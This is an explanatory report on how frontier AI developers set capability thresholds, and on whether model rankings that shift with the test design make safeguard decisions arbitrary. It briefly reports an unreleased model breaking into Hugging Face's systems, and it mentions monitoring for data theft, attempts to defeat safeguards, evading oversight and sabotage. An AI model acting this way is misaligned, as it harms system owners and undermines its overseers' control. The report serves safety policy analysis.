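# Capability thresholds in frontier safety policies when model rankings change with the task

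## How capability thresholds work and why rankings could matter

A frontier safety policy is a document in which an AI developer sets out which model capabilities would call for which safeguards. "Frontier" models are the most advanced models of the day. The policy relies on capability thresholds, which are descriptions or measured levels of ability at which the developer says stronger safeguards become necessary. Developers judge whether a model has reached a threshold partly from test results, and changing the tests can change how the same models rank.

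*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, the research organisation that introduced the concept in 2023, lists twelve companies with a published policy. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies had promised to write one, and four more joined them later. All twelve policies contain safeguards for models in use, and nine contain capability thresholds. Thresholds that began as voluntary promises may now carry legal weight. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they define and assess their thresholds, and to comply with it. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories for "measurable" risk tiers.

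### From a threat to a safeguard

Most of these policies follow the same steps. The developer first identifies a threat, meaning a plausible way a model could contribute to severe harm, such as by helping an amateur make a biological weapon. It then works out what a model would have to be able to do to pose that threat, and this becomes the capability threshold. The developer tests its models for that ability and uses the results to make a trigger decision, which is a judgment about whether a given model has crossed the threshold. If it has, the policy requires the safeguards attached to that threshold.

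OpenAI went through the whole process, from threat to safeguards, with its Astra model in the summer of 2026. The threat was cyberattack, and the threshold was the level OpenAI calls Critical. Shortly before the release, OpenAI explained that a model can reach this level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. According to OpenAI's first notice on the matter, test results "in addition to expert assessments" led the company to conclude that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) dates this provisional finding to August 7. The finding was firm by the release on September 3. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, OpenAI responded by encrypting the saved copies of the model, isolating the computers on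 which it ran, monitoring all its work with tools, and requiring it to pass an alignment evaluation (a check for unwanted behaviour) before staff could use it.

Deciding correctly whether a model has crossed a threshold matters partly because the safeguards use computing power and can delay work. OpenAI estimated in August that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored, and a significant number of Astra workloads were paused until engineers had moved them to more secure systems. A developer that wrongly concludes a model has crossed a threshold takes on these burdens unnecessarily, while one that misses a crossing leaves a dangerous model without the protection it had itself considered necessary.

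The judgment about which threshold a model has reached can also determine when safeguards are required. Under OpenAI's policy, a model at High, the lower of its two levels, needs safeguards before release, while a model at Critical needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the current version, criticizes the policy for mostly leaving open how much assurance the safeguards must provide.

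### The policies of three developers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 8, 2026) is meant to protect against catastrophic harm from chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems that pursue their own aims, and automated research fast enough to upset international security. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts, the first version, from September 2023, paired capability levels with required protections and committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put them in place in time. Since version 3.0, from February 2026, the policy has listed for each threshold the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its competitors do and those it recommends for the whole industry but cannot promise to take alone. Anthropic's reason is that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

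The current version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its second, is dated April 15, 2025. It is meant to prevent severe harm in three "tracked categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning AI's ability to speed up AI research. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but by August the company was rewriting it, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. The title refers to an incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The framework's three categories and two capability levels were still in use in November, when OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

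Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 17, 2026) addresses severe risks from its models' "high-impact capabilities." METR lists the risk areas in the preceding version as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, and misalignment, meaning AI that acts against the intentions of the people in charge of it. Version 3.1 merges the last two areas, according to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and derives each one by identifying the minimum capabilities a model would need to open a given path to severe harm. The commentary welcomes the update overall but notes that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

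### Tests, versions of tests and rankings

No single test can establish that a model would help someone build a weapon, so a developer judges each kind of capability with a set of tests, called an evaluation suite. OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2, for example, has separate groups of tests for High biological, Critical biological, Critical cybersecurity and High self-improvement capabilities. It also includes "additional informational assessments", which suggests that OpenAI does not give every test the same role in deciding whether a model has reached a threshold.

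Any of these tests could have been designed somewhat differently. Task variants are versions of a test meant to measure the same ability. They may differ in the questions, the wording of the instructions, the tools the model may use, the time or computing budget, or how the examiner scores the answers.

Some of these choices concern elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance. A model that fails on a quick first attempt may succeed with a better prompt or more time to reason, and a determined attacker would supply both. In an August update on its GPT-5.6 model, OpenAI said it tests capabilities at the maximum reasoning effort to find an upper bound, but runs its other safety tests at the lowest setting, which is closer to everyday use. METR found that seven of the twelve policies express an intention to elicit full capabilities.

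A ranking reversal occurs when one model beats another on one variant of a task and loses to it on a different variant. Suppose a developer hides 100 flaws in a body of software and asks two models to find them. With short instructions and a single attempt, Model A finds 58 flaws and Model B finds 51. The developer then repeats the test on the same flaws, but provides a debugging tool and allows ten attempts. Model A now finds 66 and Model B finds 74. Both versions are sensible ways to measure skill at finding flaws, but the models rank differently on them. The order changed because the tool and extra attempts helped Model B more, allowing it to find 23 more flaws while Model A found only 8 more.

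Rankings that change with the task may not matter for a safety policy, because a threshold usually describes what a model can do rather than how it compares with other models. A model that can help an amateur make a weapon is dangerous whether it ranks first or fifth.

Yet developers do sometimes rely on rankings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 begins its summary of the risk evaluations by stating that the model is "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. Fable 5 is used as a reference model, meaning that its safety finding carries over to a new model judged no more capable. Anthropic also reports that Opus 5 shows no new concerning alignment properties, so its safety case does not rest on the comparison alone. But if an equally reasonable set of tests had ranked Opus 5 higher, Anthropic could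 not have used the comparison to support that case.

Reversals can also matter indirectly, as a sign that scores depend on how the tester built the test. A ruling that relies on those scores may also depend on the test's design.

### The argument from unstable rankings

These observations can be put together into an argument against capability thresholds as developers now use them:

1. Trigger decisions rest on test results.
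2. The order of models in those results changes between task variants that are supposed to be equivalent.
3. The policies do not say which variants count or how to combine them.
4. So whether safeguards apply to a model is partly arbitrary.

It is reasonable to call a ruling "arbitrary" if two competent teams could apply the same policy to the same model, make no mistakes, and still reach opposite conclusions because they chose different versions of the tests.

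The argument holds only if trigger decisions depend on test results, so that different scores would lead to a different ruling. METR's description partly supports this, since under most policies developers compare evaluation results with the thresholds. Amazon's policy goes further and ties safeguards to evaluations that "demonstrate" that a model has crossed a threshold. But experts also contributed to the ruling on Astra, and Google DeepMind (2025) describes "holistic assessments" that include explicit decisions about which risks are acceptable. If the experts would have reached the same conclusion under any plausible set of scores, unstable rankings would not change the ruling. The ruling would then depend on the choice of experts, which is a separate problem from unstable rankings.

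The claim about the order of models depends on three conditions. First, the swaps must be larger than chance would produce between two runs of the same test. Second, they must occur between versions that measure the same ability, which is harder to establish than it looks. In the invented example, a defender of the policies could reply that the version with the debugging tool is the better test, because it comes closer to what an attacker could achieve, and that the developer should ignore the other one. Third, the swaps must affect models whose status is in doubt. Such models exist. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol together in November 2026 and placed only Astra at High for self-improvement, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported. This does not show that another version of the tests would have moved either model across the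 threshold.

Anthropic acknowledges much of what the policies leave unspecified. Its own policy states that the company cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. Microsoft's policy defends qualitative thresholds because they offer flexibility while the science is young. xAI and Magic are exceptions, and METR singles them out for their heavy emphasis on quantitative benchmarks. A commitment to full elicitation partly fills this gap, since it tells testers to prefer the prompt, tools and budget that bring out the most capability. But it does not tell them which questions to ask or how to weigh a high score on one test against a low score on another. The argument also assumes that developers have no unpublished rule for these choices. A developer could settle its tests and its method of combining them before it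 sees any results, without including either in its policy.

Even if all of this holds, a swap in the rankings matters only if it changes the developer's ruling on a model and that ruling changes the safeguards. In the example of the two invented models, if the developer sets the threshold at 40 flaws, both models cross it on both versions of the test, and the reversal has no effect. If the threshold is 70, Model B crosses it only with the debugging tool, so the ruling depends on which version the developer uses. If the developer asks only whether Model B is more capable than an already assessed Model A, the reversal changes the answer regardless of the threshold.

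A developer's safeguards also may not depend strictly on its ruling about whether a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its existing protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons, so a small change in a new model's rank would not necessarily remove them. Google DeepMind reports that it applies some mitigations before a model reaches a critical level. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra when it could say only that the model might be at Critical. When a developer acts early, its safety margin may cover a modest shift in scores. But the developer still has to decide when to take early action, and if it uses test scores to decide, a shift in scores could affect that decision too.

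## Thresholds that set a level and thresholds that compare models

Whether a ranking reversal can change a trigger decision depends first on how the developer words the threshold. A level threshold is met when a model can do a stated thing, whatever other models can do, while a comparison threshold is met when a model is more capable than some earlier or rival model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind word most of their thresholds for dangerous abilities as levels, which they can apply without ranking models. Comparisons appear mainly in the rules about which models to examine closely, where a reversal can determine the outcome.

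### The wording of level thresholds

All three developers have thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, so their wording is easiest to compare there. The table paraphrases these thresholds, and its last column gives the baseline, the situation each developer compares against when measuring how much a model helps.

| Threshold | What the model can do | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and then use, a weapon that could cause a catastrophe | None stated |
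| Anthropic, novel weapons | Let a well-funded team do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists | A world with only the AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI, High | Give novices meaningful help that enables them to create known threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering process without human help | None stated |
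| Google DeepMind, tracked level | Help actors with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant, but not severe, harm | No generative AI |
| Google DeepMind, critical level | Help the same actors enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | No generative AI |

None of these descriptions mentions a rival model or the developer's own previous one. A model meets Anthropic's threshold for non-novel weapons if it can "significantly help" people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to "create/obtain and deploy" a weapon with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". To apply this threshold, Anthropic has to estimate how much further such people would get with the model than without it.

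Anthropic attaches no number to "significantly", so two competent teams could look at the same results and disagree about whether the help was significant. But their disagreement would be about where the threshold lies, and it could arise even if only one AI model existed.

The words "create/obtain and deploy" also leave it unclear whether a model has to help with every stage of an attack. OpenAI's tests divide the creation of a biological threat into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Suppose Model A gives better advice on acquisition and Model B on magnification. A test would rank A first if it had many acquisition questions and B first if it had many magnification questions. If both models could get a novice through all five stages, both have crossed the threshold and their order is irrelevant. If both leave the novice stuck at formulation, and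 the developer reads the threshold as covering the whole process, neither has crossed it. The results differ only if one model can get the novice through all five stages and the other cannot, which a developer can find out by examining each model separately.

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns systems that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. It describes a team that might have millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading international programmes. The team's work would include designing, testing, formulating and spreading an agent that could cause consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. The comparison is between a model and a human specialist. "Functionally" suggests that the model need not know everything the specialist knows, as long as the team can reach the same result without recruiting one. Two models with quite different strengths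 could therefore both meet the threshold, or both fail to meet it.

Anthropic has changed this wording more than once. In version 2.2, in force until February 2026, the upper threshold concerned substantial help to the weapons programmes of "moderately resourced" states, for example by speeding up existing processes. Anthropic revised the threshold in version 3.3, in May 2026, to match the threat more closely. Such a change can move a model across a threshold even if every test score stays the same, but both versions of the wording set a level.

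OpenAI's thresholds often join two abilities with "or". A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets when given only a general goal. If one model qualified through the first ability and another through the second, their ranking would depend on how testers weighted the two skills, but both would be Critical. In both cases, the framework prescribes a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards.

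When OpenAI placed Astra at Critical in September 2026, it justified the decision by describing what Astra could do with the right tools and access. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also called the model "a significant step up in cyber capabilities". Only the first description is relevant to the threshold, because a model can improve greatly on its predecessor and still fall short of Critical, or improve slightly and reach it if the predecessor was already close.

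Google DeepMind defines its misuse thresholds by the harm that would follow rather than by a list of skills. A model reaches the critical level for cyberattacks, for instance, if it provides enough "uplift", or added ability, to increase expected harm on a severe scale. Expected harm depends on the model, how many people would attempt an attack, and how good the defences are. Google DeepMind could therefore revise its verdict on a model without any new test result if the number of likely attackers or the quality of the defences changed, and it would still not need to know how the model ranked against others.

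Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework also introduced "tracked" levels, which cover significant risks that may appear before a model reaches a critical level. One of them concerns stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to evade basic oversight and use facts about its own deployment. A model reaches this level if Google DeepMind "cannot rule out" that it would significantly undermine human control without further safeguards. Under a threshold worded like this, conflicting test results are a reason to apply safeguards, because the developer will find it harder to rule out the danger if a model appears harmless on one version of a test but not on another.

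### Why a fixed baseline matters

Several level thresholds do contain a comparison, but with a fixed point in the past. OpenAI measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement if its effect, compared with the researchers' situation in 2024, is like giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant.

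Measuring against a baseline with a fixed date keeps these thresholds from becoming comparison thresholds. If the baseline were instead "whatever is available today", a model that could guide a novice through making a weapon would add little once a rival had released a model that could do the same, and the developer could conclude that its own model had not crossed the threshold. That conclusion would depend on how the two models compared, and so on the choice of tests.

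Anthropic's threshold for non-novel weapons has no date, so the wording alone does not rule out the moving baseline. But elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic commits to acknowledging when its models pose significant risks "in absolute terms", even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. That commitment fits a fixed baseline better.

Some thresholds in these policies depend on more than a model's abilities. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a "moderate capacity" for acting on their own and for subterfuge. A weaker model with wide access inside an AI company could therefore meet this threshold when a stronger model with little access does not. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also have thresholds for how fast capabilities improve over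 a series of models, such as Anthropic's test for a doubling in the pace of AI progress.

### Rules that compare one model with another

A frontier safety policy normally covers only frontier models, and some definitions of "frontier" depend on a comparison with other models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body in which AI developers discuss safety, defines a frontier model as one that outperforms models already widely deployed. Google DeepMind defines it as one whose general capabilities "near or exceed those of other Google models". Under either definition, a model near the boundary could count as frontier on one set of tests and not on another. The word "near" in Google DeepMind's definition reduces this problem, because a model slightly less capable than the company's best one still counts.

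Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, an earlier version, contained the most precise comparison of this kind. Anthropic first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last model to undergo a comprehensive assessment. A model met this description if it performed better on automated tests in risk-relevant domains by an amount equivalent to at least a fourfold increase in effective compute, or if six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated since the last assessment.

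Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the training methods. In an example from Anthropic's current policy, three times as much computing power and methods three times as efficient make a ninefold increase in effective compute. Expressing test results in this unit gives the comparison a clear cut-off, but the result still depends on which tests are used. A set of long programming tasks might put a new model at 4.5 times the effective compute of the old one, while a set of short questions might put it at 3.5. Under the rule Anthropic had, the first result would have led to a comprehensive assessment, while the second would have meant that "no further testing is necessary".

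A reversal, or even a modest change in the gap between two models, could thus determine whether Anthropic looked for dangerous capabilities at all. The policy had two protections against a misleading result. The choice of tests could not affect the six-month condition, which was based on elapsed time because Anthropic had no good way to measure the effect of those improvements. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, could also order a full assessment at their discretion.

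The current version, 3.4, has a looser comparison with milder consequences. Anthropic commits to publishing a separate risk analysis when it publicly releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. Anthropic does not define "significantly", name the tests or say how to combine them, so two teams could easily disagree about whether a borderline model qualifies.

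If Anthropic wrongly decides that a model is not significantly more capable, however, the main effect is a delay in publishing an analysis of it. The company also publishes a general Risk Report every three to six months, and each one covers all models in public use on a date no more than 30 days before publication. A model released just after that date would be covered by the next report within about seven months. The comparison determines when Anthropic publishes an analysis, not which safeguards the model needs, although the analysis may show that it needs more.

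The two versions also differ in which models a new model is compared with. Under version 2.2, Anthropic used the last model it had comprehensively assessed, and kept using it until the next comprehensive assessment. Under version 3.4, an analysis in a system card is enough to add a model to the comparison group for the next one. Suppose a lead of 10 points on some scale counts as significant, and each of four releases scores 4 points more than the one before. If every release has a risk analysis in its system card, none leads the analysed models by 10 points, although the fourth is 16 points above the starting point. With a fixed point of comparison, the third release would be 12 points ahead and would trigger a new assessment. How much this matters depends on how thorough the system cards are, and the regular Risk Reports limit how long such a drift could continue.

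Anthropic uses a different comparison for models it deploys only internally. It must publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that such a model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that "significantly exceed" those of all models it has already analysed. This rule compares risks rather than capabilities, so a model with the same test scores but wider access or worse behaviour could trigger it. The rule does not cover chemical and biological weapons.

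### Comparisons used because a level is hard to judge

One of Anthropic's level thresholds concerned whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. In February, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not, but said that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It gave this difficulty as its reason for adding a comparison between models. When it launched Opus 4.5, it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model "clearly exceeding" Opus 4.5's capabilities, and it published one for Opus 4.6.

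Here the comparison favoured caution, because Anthropic had to examine the risk without first finding that the model had crossed the threshold. The promise also named a fixed reference point, Opus 4.5, so it becomes less sensitive to reversals over time. The choice of tests could matter for a model about as capable as Opus 4.5, but once every new model is far ahead of it on any reasonable test, reversals among the new models make no difference. A rule that always refers to the latest assessed model stays sensitive to reversals, because the next model may always be close to that one.

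OpenAI has tied a safeguard directly to a comparison between models. After the Hugging Face incident in the summer of 2026, it expanded its monitoring of models during development. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which check for behaviour such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI requires this monitoring for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and for evaluations whenever they involve tools and a model "of Sol capability or higher". Sol is another OpenAI model, and OpenAI does not explain in its announcement how to measure Sol capability. If a new model beat Sol on one set of tests and lost to it on another, the choice of tests could determine whether the monitoring was compulsory.

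OpenAI decided to monitor all of Astra's work with tools because of a judgement about Astra's capability level. The decision applied to Astra by name, so it did not depend on how Astra ranked against Sol.

The EU's Code of Practice eases some of a developer's duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. A more capable model can be safer if it has better safeguards or behaves more reliably. But a developer that uses capability tests to support a claim of safety has to deal with mixed results, for instance if the new model scores lower than the reference model on four tests and higher on a fifth. If a single higher score disqualifies the model from the lighter treatment, the developer has to do more work. If only the average counts, the higher score could go unnoticed, even if the fifth test measured the most dangerous skill.

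### Comparisons with other developers' models

Rival models can also affect safeguards after a model has crossed a level threshold. Google DeepMind recommends a level of security for each critical capability, but may adjust it if a model's capabilities are not "meaningfully different" from those of publicly available models with weaker protection. The reasoning is that securing one model achieves little if attackers can get an equally useful one elsewhere. A reversal in model rankings could affect this recommendation. Google's model might be clearly ahead of the public ones on one set of tests, which would support the stronger security, but level with them on another.

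OpenAI has a narrower rule. It may lower its requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model at High or Critical without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The rule depends on whether the other developer's model has reached one of these levels, not on whether it ranks above or below OpenAI's.

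Anthropic's policy makes approval harder to obtain when a major reason for a decision to go ahead is the argument that its models add little to the existing risk. Anthropic must then explain how its models compare with competitors' models, and its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must explicitly approve the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve an ordinary report.

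### Carrying a finding over to a new model

A developer can also use a comparison to apply a level threshold that doesn't mention one. For example, a developer that has found a reference model to be below the threshold may judge a new model to be no more capable and conclude that the new model is also below it.

Anthropic used a comparison with Fable 5 to apply a finding about alignment risk to Claude Opus 5. Alignment risk depends on how a model tends to behave as well as on what it can do. A less capable model could still be more inclined to deceive its users, so Anthropic also needed separate evidence about the alignment of Opus 5.

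OpenAI generally allows findings about one model to apply to models made from it. Developers often make new models from existing ones by training a smaller model to imitate a larger one (distillation), training a model further on selected material (fine-tuning), or storing a model's numbers less precisely to save computing power (quantization). If the original model was below High, OpenAI ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for the new one unless there is reason to believe it is significantly more capable.

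Google DeepMind fully assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, apart from some low-risk releases to small groups. For later versions of the model, it first checks for new capabilities or material improvements since the last version it assessed. It repeats the full assessment only if it finds such a change and believes the change could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. In the initial check, it considers the model's origin, size, performance on general benchmarks and the kinds of data it handles.

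Developers have good reason to carry findings over from one model to another, because full assessments take time and developers now release many versions of each model. If a new version differs from the old one only in being cheaper to run, repeating months of work with biologists may teach the developer very little. Carrying findings over is also sound if the new model is no more capable than the reference model in the dangerous domain, but it is doubtful if the developer has compared only overall capability.

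### A model that is weaker overall but stronger in biology

In a hypothetical example, a reference model scores 70 on a broad set of tests and 40 on a set of biology tests. The developer makes a smaller model and trains it further on biological research. The new model scores 66 on the broad set, so it ranks below the reference model, but it scores 52 in biology. The example assumes that the biology score accurately measures the dangerous ability.

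If the threshold corresponds to a biology score of 60, both models are below it. The developer reaches the right conclusion by carrying the finding over, even though the new model is more capable in the domain that matters. If the threshold corresponds to 50, the reference model is below it and the new model is above it, and the developer would leave a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs. In general, the conclusion is correct as long as

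new model's lead in the domain < reference model's distance below the threshold.

In the example, the lead is 12 points, and the distance is 20 points in one case and 10 in the other. This condition doesn't include the overall scores of 70 and 66, which are useful only as indirect evidence about the lead in biology. That evidence is good when a model's abilities tend to rise and fall together, but poor when a developer has trained a model specifically for one field.

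The policies would handle this model differently. Under Anthropic's version 2.2, the comparison used tests in risk-relevant domains, so the preliminary check could have detected the gain in biology. But Anthropic did not say whether a fourfold improvement in one domain was enough or the tests had to show it as a group. If they had to show it as a group, the gain in biology might have been too small to lead to a full assessment.

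Under version 3.4, whether the new model's release requires a separate analysis depends on what "more capable" means. If Anthropic judges capability as a whole, the new model is weaker than one it has already analysed and would not need its own analysis. If Anthropic judges each risk area separately, the model could need one because of its biology score. The choice would have little practical effect at the lower of the two weapons thresholds, because Anthropic intends to keep its existing protections there either way. The effect would be larger at the threshold for novel weapons, where Anthropic plans to extend those protections to more uses of the model.

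Under Google DeepMind's framework, the biology model might not count as a frontier model, because that depends on its general capabilities. For models outside the frontier, Google DeepMind says only that it "may" check whether a full assessment is necessary. If the company treated the model as a later version of one it had already assessed, general benchmarks would not show the improvement in biology. The company could still notice the improvement, because the rule covers "meaningful new capabilities" as well as higher scores, and because it may run lighter versions of its tests for specific dangers to confirm that a model remains below a threshold. These tests would probably catch the problem, but the framework does not require them.

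OpenAI's main rule on scope suits this case well, because it covers any deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold whose risks no existing safeguards report addresses. Since OpenAI has separate thresholds for biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement, a model trained on biological research could qualify on biology alone, however weak it was at everything else. By contrast, the rule on distilled and fine-tuned models presumes that nothing needs to change. Extra training in biology would be an obvious reason to set that presumption aside, if the decision-makers knew about it. If the model's status is unclear, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that oversees the framework, decides whether the framework covers it.

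Mistakes are less dangerous when a developer carries over the opposite finding, that the reference model has already crossed a threshold, and applies the same safeguards to the new model without testing it separately. If the new model is weaker in that domain, the developer bears some unnecessary cost and its users face some unnecessary restrictions. But the new model may have reached a higher threshold and need stricter safeguards. For example, a model given the safeguards for OpenAI's High level may already be at the Critical level.

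## How far rankings move between task variants

The argument from unstable rankings depends on the claim that models change places between versions of a test that should be equivalent. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani et al., 2021) argues that a model's rank depends heavily on which tasks the testers happen to choose. Several research groups have since measured the effect by keeping the models the same and varying the test. Their results range from identical rankings to rankings that barely resemble each other. Models with similar scores swap places easily, while a model with a large lead usually keeps it.

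### Measures of agreement between rankings

Researchers often measure agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings of the same models. They look at every possible pair of models, count the pairs that both rankings put in the same order, subtract the pairs that they put in opposite orders, and divide by the total:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs.

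Tau is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when they are exactly opposite, and 0 when they disagree on as many pairs of models as they agree on. The pairwise reversal rate is the share of pairs that the two rankings put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, tau equals 1 minus twice the reversal rate, so a tau of 0.8 means that one pair in ten has changed order, and a tau of 0.5 means that one in four has.

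The top-place flip rate is the share of comparisons in which a different model comes first. It matters for rules that compare a new model with the most capable one so far. Kendall's W measures agreement among any number of rankings at once. For m rankings of n models, researchers add up each model's ranks and calculate

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)),

where S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total and the average total. W is 1 if all the rankings agree and 0 if every model has the same total.

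If one task variant ranks four models A, B, C, D and another ranks them B, A, D, C, two of the six pairs, A–B and C–D, change order. The reversal rate is 2/6, or 33%, and tau is (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. The top model changes from A to B, so the flip rate for this single comparison is 100%. The models' rank totals are 3, 3, 7 and 7, so S is 16 and W is 12 × 16 / (4 × 60) = 0.8.

The same two rankings therefore look similar by W and quite different by tau, so figures based on different measures aren't comparable. All four measures also ignore the size of the gaps between models, so swapping two models 0.1 points apart counts as much as swapping two that are 30 points apart.

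### Why models change places

Model rankings can change because of chance, because testers elicit one model's abilities better than another's, or because the models are good at different things.

Chance affects rankings because a test contains only a sample of the possible tasks, and because a model may succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. In the invented example of the 100 hidden flaws, Model A found 58 and Model B found 51. If each flaw counts as an independent try, the standard error of the gap (its typical variation by chance) is about 7 points, as large as the gap. Even if 58% and 51% were the models' true success rates, B would come out ahead on about one in six new sets of 100 flaws.

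In the same example, elicitation reversed the order, with the debugging tool and extra attempts putting Model B ahead. Using the same settings for every model doesn't guarantee equal elicitation. If one developer trained its model with a particular set of tools and another didn't, a test with those tools shows the first model at its best and the second well below its best.

Real differences arise because developers train models on different material and for different purposes. Which of two such models ranks higher depends on the mix of questions, and each ranking is correct for its own mix.

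Testers can check whether a reversal was due to chance by adding new questions and repeating runs. They can check whether it came from a poor prompt or missing tools by putting more elicitation effort into every model. If the reversal remains after both checks, it probably reflects a real difference.

### What happens when researchers vary the test

Three studies from 2026 report Kendall's tau. Subasic, Levert and colleagues reworded the instructions that AI graders follow when they mark other models' answers (*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*). Afolabi and Lee varied a test of document parsing, which means turning images of pages into structured text (*RankShift*). Qian, Huang and colleagues compared 15 well-known tests of mathematics, reasoning and knowledge to see whether they rank models alike (*Benchmark²*).

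| What differed between the rankings | Models | Mean tau | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the grader's instructions, factual questions | 4 | 0.18 | Subasic and colleagues |
| Format of the reference answers, text matched piece by piece | 16 | 0.33 | Afolabi and Lee |
| Type of page | 16 | 0.48 | Afolabi and Lee |
| AIME 2024 against four other mathematics tests | 11 | 0.52 | Qian and colleagues |
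| Wording of the grader's instructions, summaries | 4 | 0.64 | Subasic and colleagues |
| Scoring formula | 16 | 0.78 | Afolabi and Lee |
| ARC against four other reasoning tests | 11 | 0.79 | Qian and colleagues |
| Original pages against scans of the same pages | 16 | 0.80 | Afolabi and Lee |
| Wording of the grader's instructions, everyday dialogue | 4 | 1.00 | Subasic and colleagues |

The lowest agreement figure comes from slightly rewording grading instructions. Subasic and colleagues rewrote the standard instructions for several kinds of grading in four ways. One version asked whether a response was "understandable", and another whether it was "clear and easy to comprehend". When graders received identical instructions five times, their verdicts agreed almost perfectly, with a Fleiss' kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.89. Across the reworded versions, average kappa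 ranged from 0.26 to 0.69, depending on what they were grading.

The researchers then ranked four models under five versions of the grader's instructions. On factual questions, the top-ranked model changed in three of four comparisons. GPT-4o ranged from first to third, and a Qwen model from first to last. Only the grader's instructions differed, so these changes in rank are not evidence about the four models' abilities.

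Four models make only six pairs, however, so a single swap between neighbours lowers tau from 1 to 0.67. The researchers also used only 100 examples per task in each of three rounds. The people who checked the new instructions rated them 76 out of 100 on average for whether they asked for the same evaluation as the originals, so some versions may have changed the meaning slightly. The graders' individual verdicts varied more on open-ended conversation than on factual questions, yet the ranking for everyday dialogue never changed. The four models were probably about equally good at simple factual questions, so small shifts in the grading were enough to reorder them.

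Afolabi and Lee scored the same output from 16 models against two versions of the same reference text, one in JSON, a data format, and one in Markdown, a simple way of marking up text. When the scoring program matched the output to the reference piece by piece, switching between the formats reversed the order of 32% of model pairs on average. In the worst case, three models dropped out of the top five. GLMOCR fell from 2nd to 13th, and RolmOCR rose from 14th to 5th.

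When the program compared each page as one block of text, the rankings from the two formats agreed much better, with a tau of 0.77. Piece-by-piece matching is unreliable because a correctly read paragraph can score close to zero if the program pairs it with the wrong part of the reference. In effect, the models differed in whether they divided up a page in the way the scoring program required, which has little to do with reading it correctly. Afolabi and Lee consider both formats equally defensible, so a competent tester could have chosen either.

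The changes in ranking between page types look more like differences in ability. The model dots.ocr came first overall but tenth on academic papers, and the rankings for academic papers and research reports were almost unrelated, with a tau of 0.07. Chance also contributes, because each type makes up only part of the 1,355 pages. Changing the scoring formula affected the rankings less, although it still changed which model came first.

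Document parsing is very different from weapons or hacking, and most of the 16 models are small specialist systems. But Afolabi and Lee also review studies from other fields. In *SafetyRepro* (2026), Li, Fan and Zhuang found that on every alignment benchmark they tried, the choice of test configuration could change which model appeared safer. Kendiukhov found reversal rates between 0% and 32% in tests of models that infer how genes regulate one another. The upper figure is about the same as the reversal rate for document parsing.

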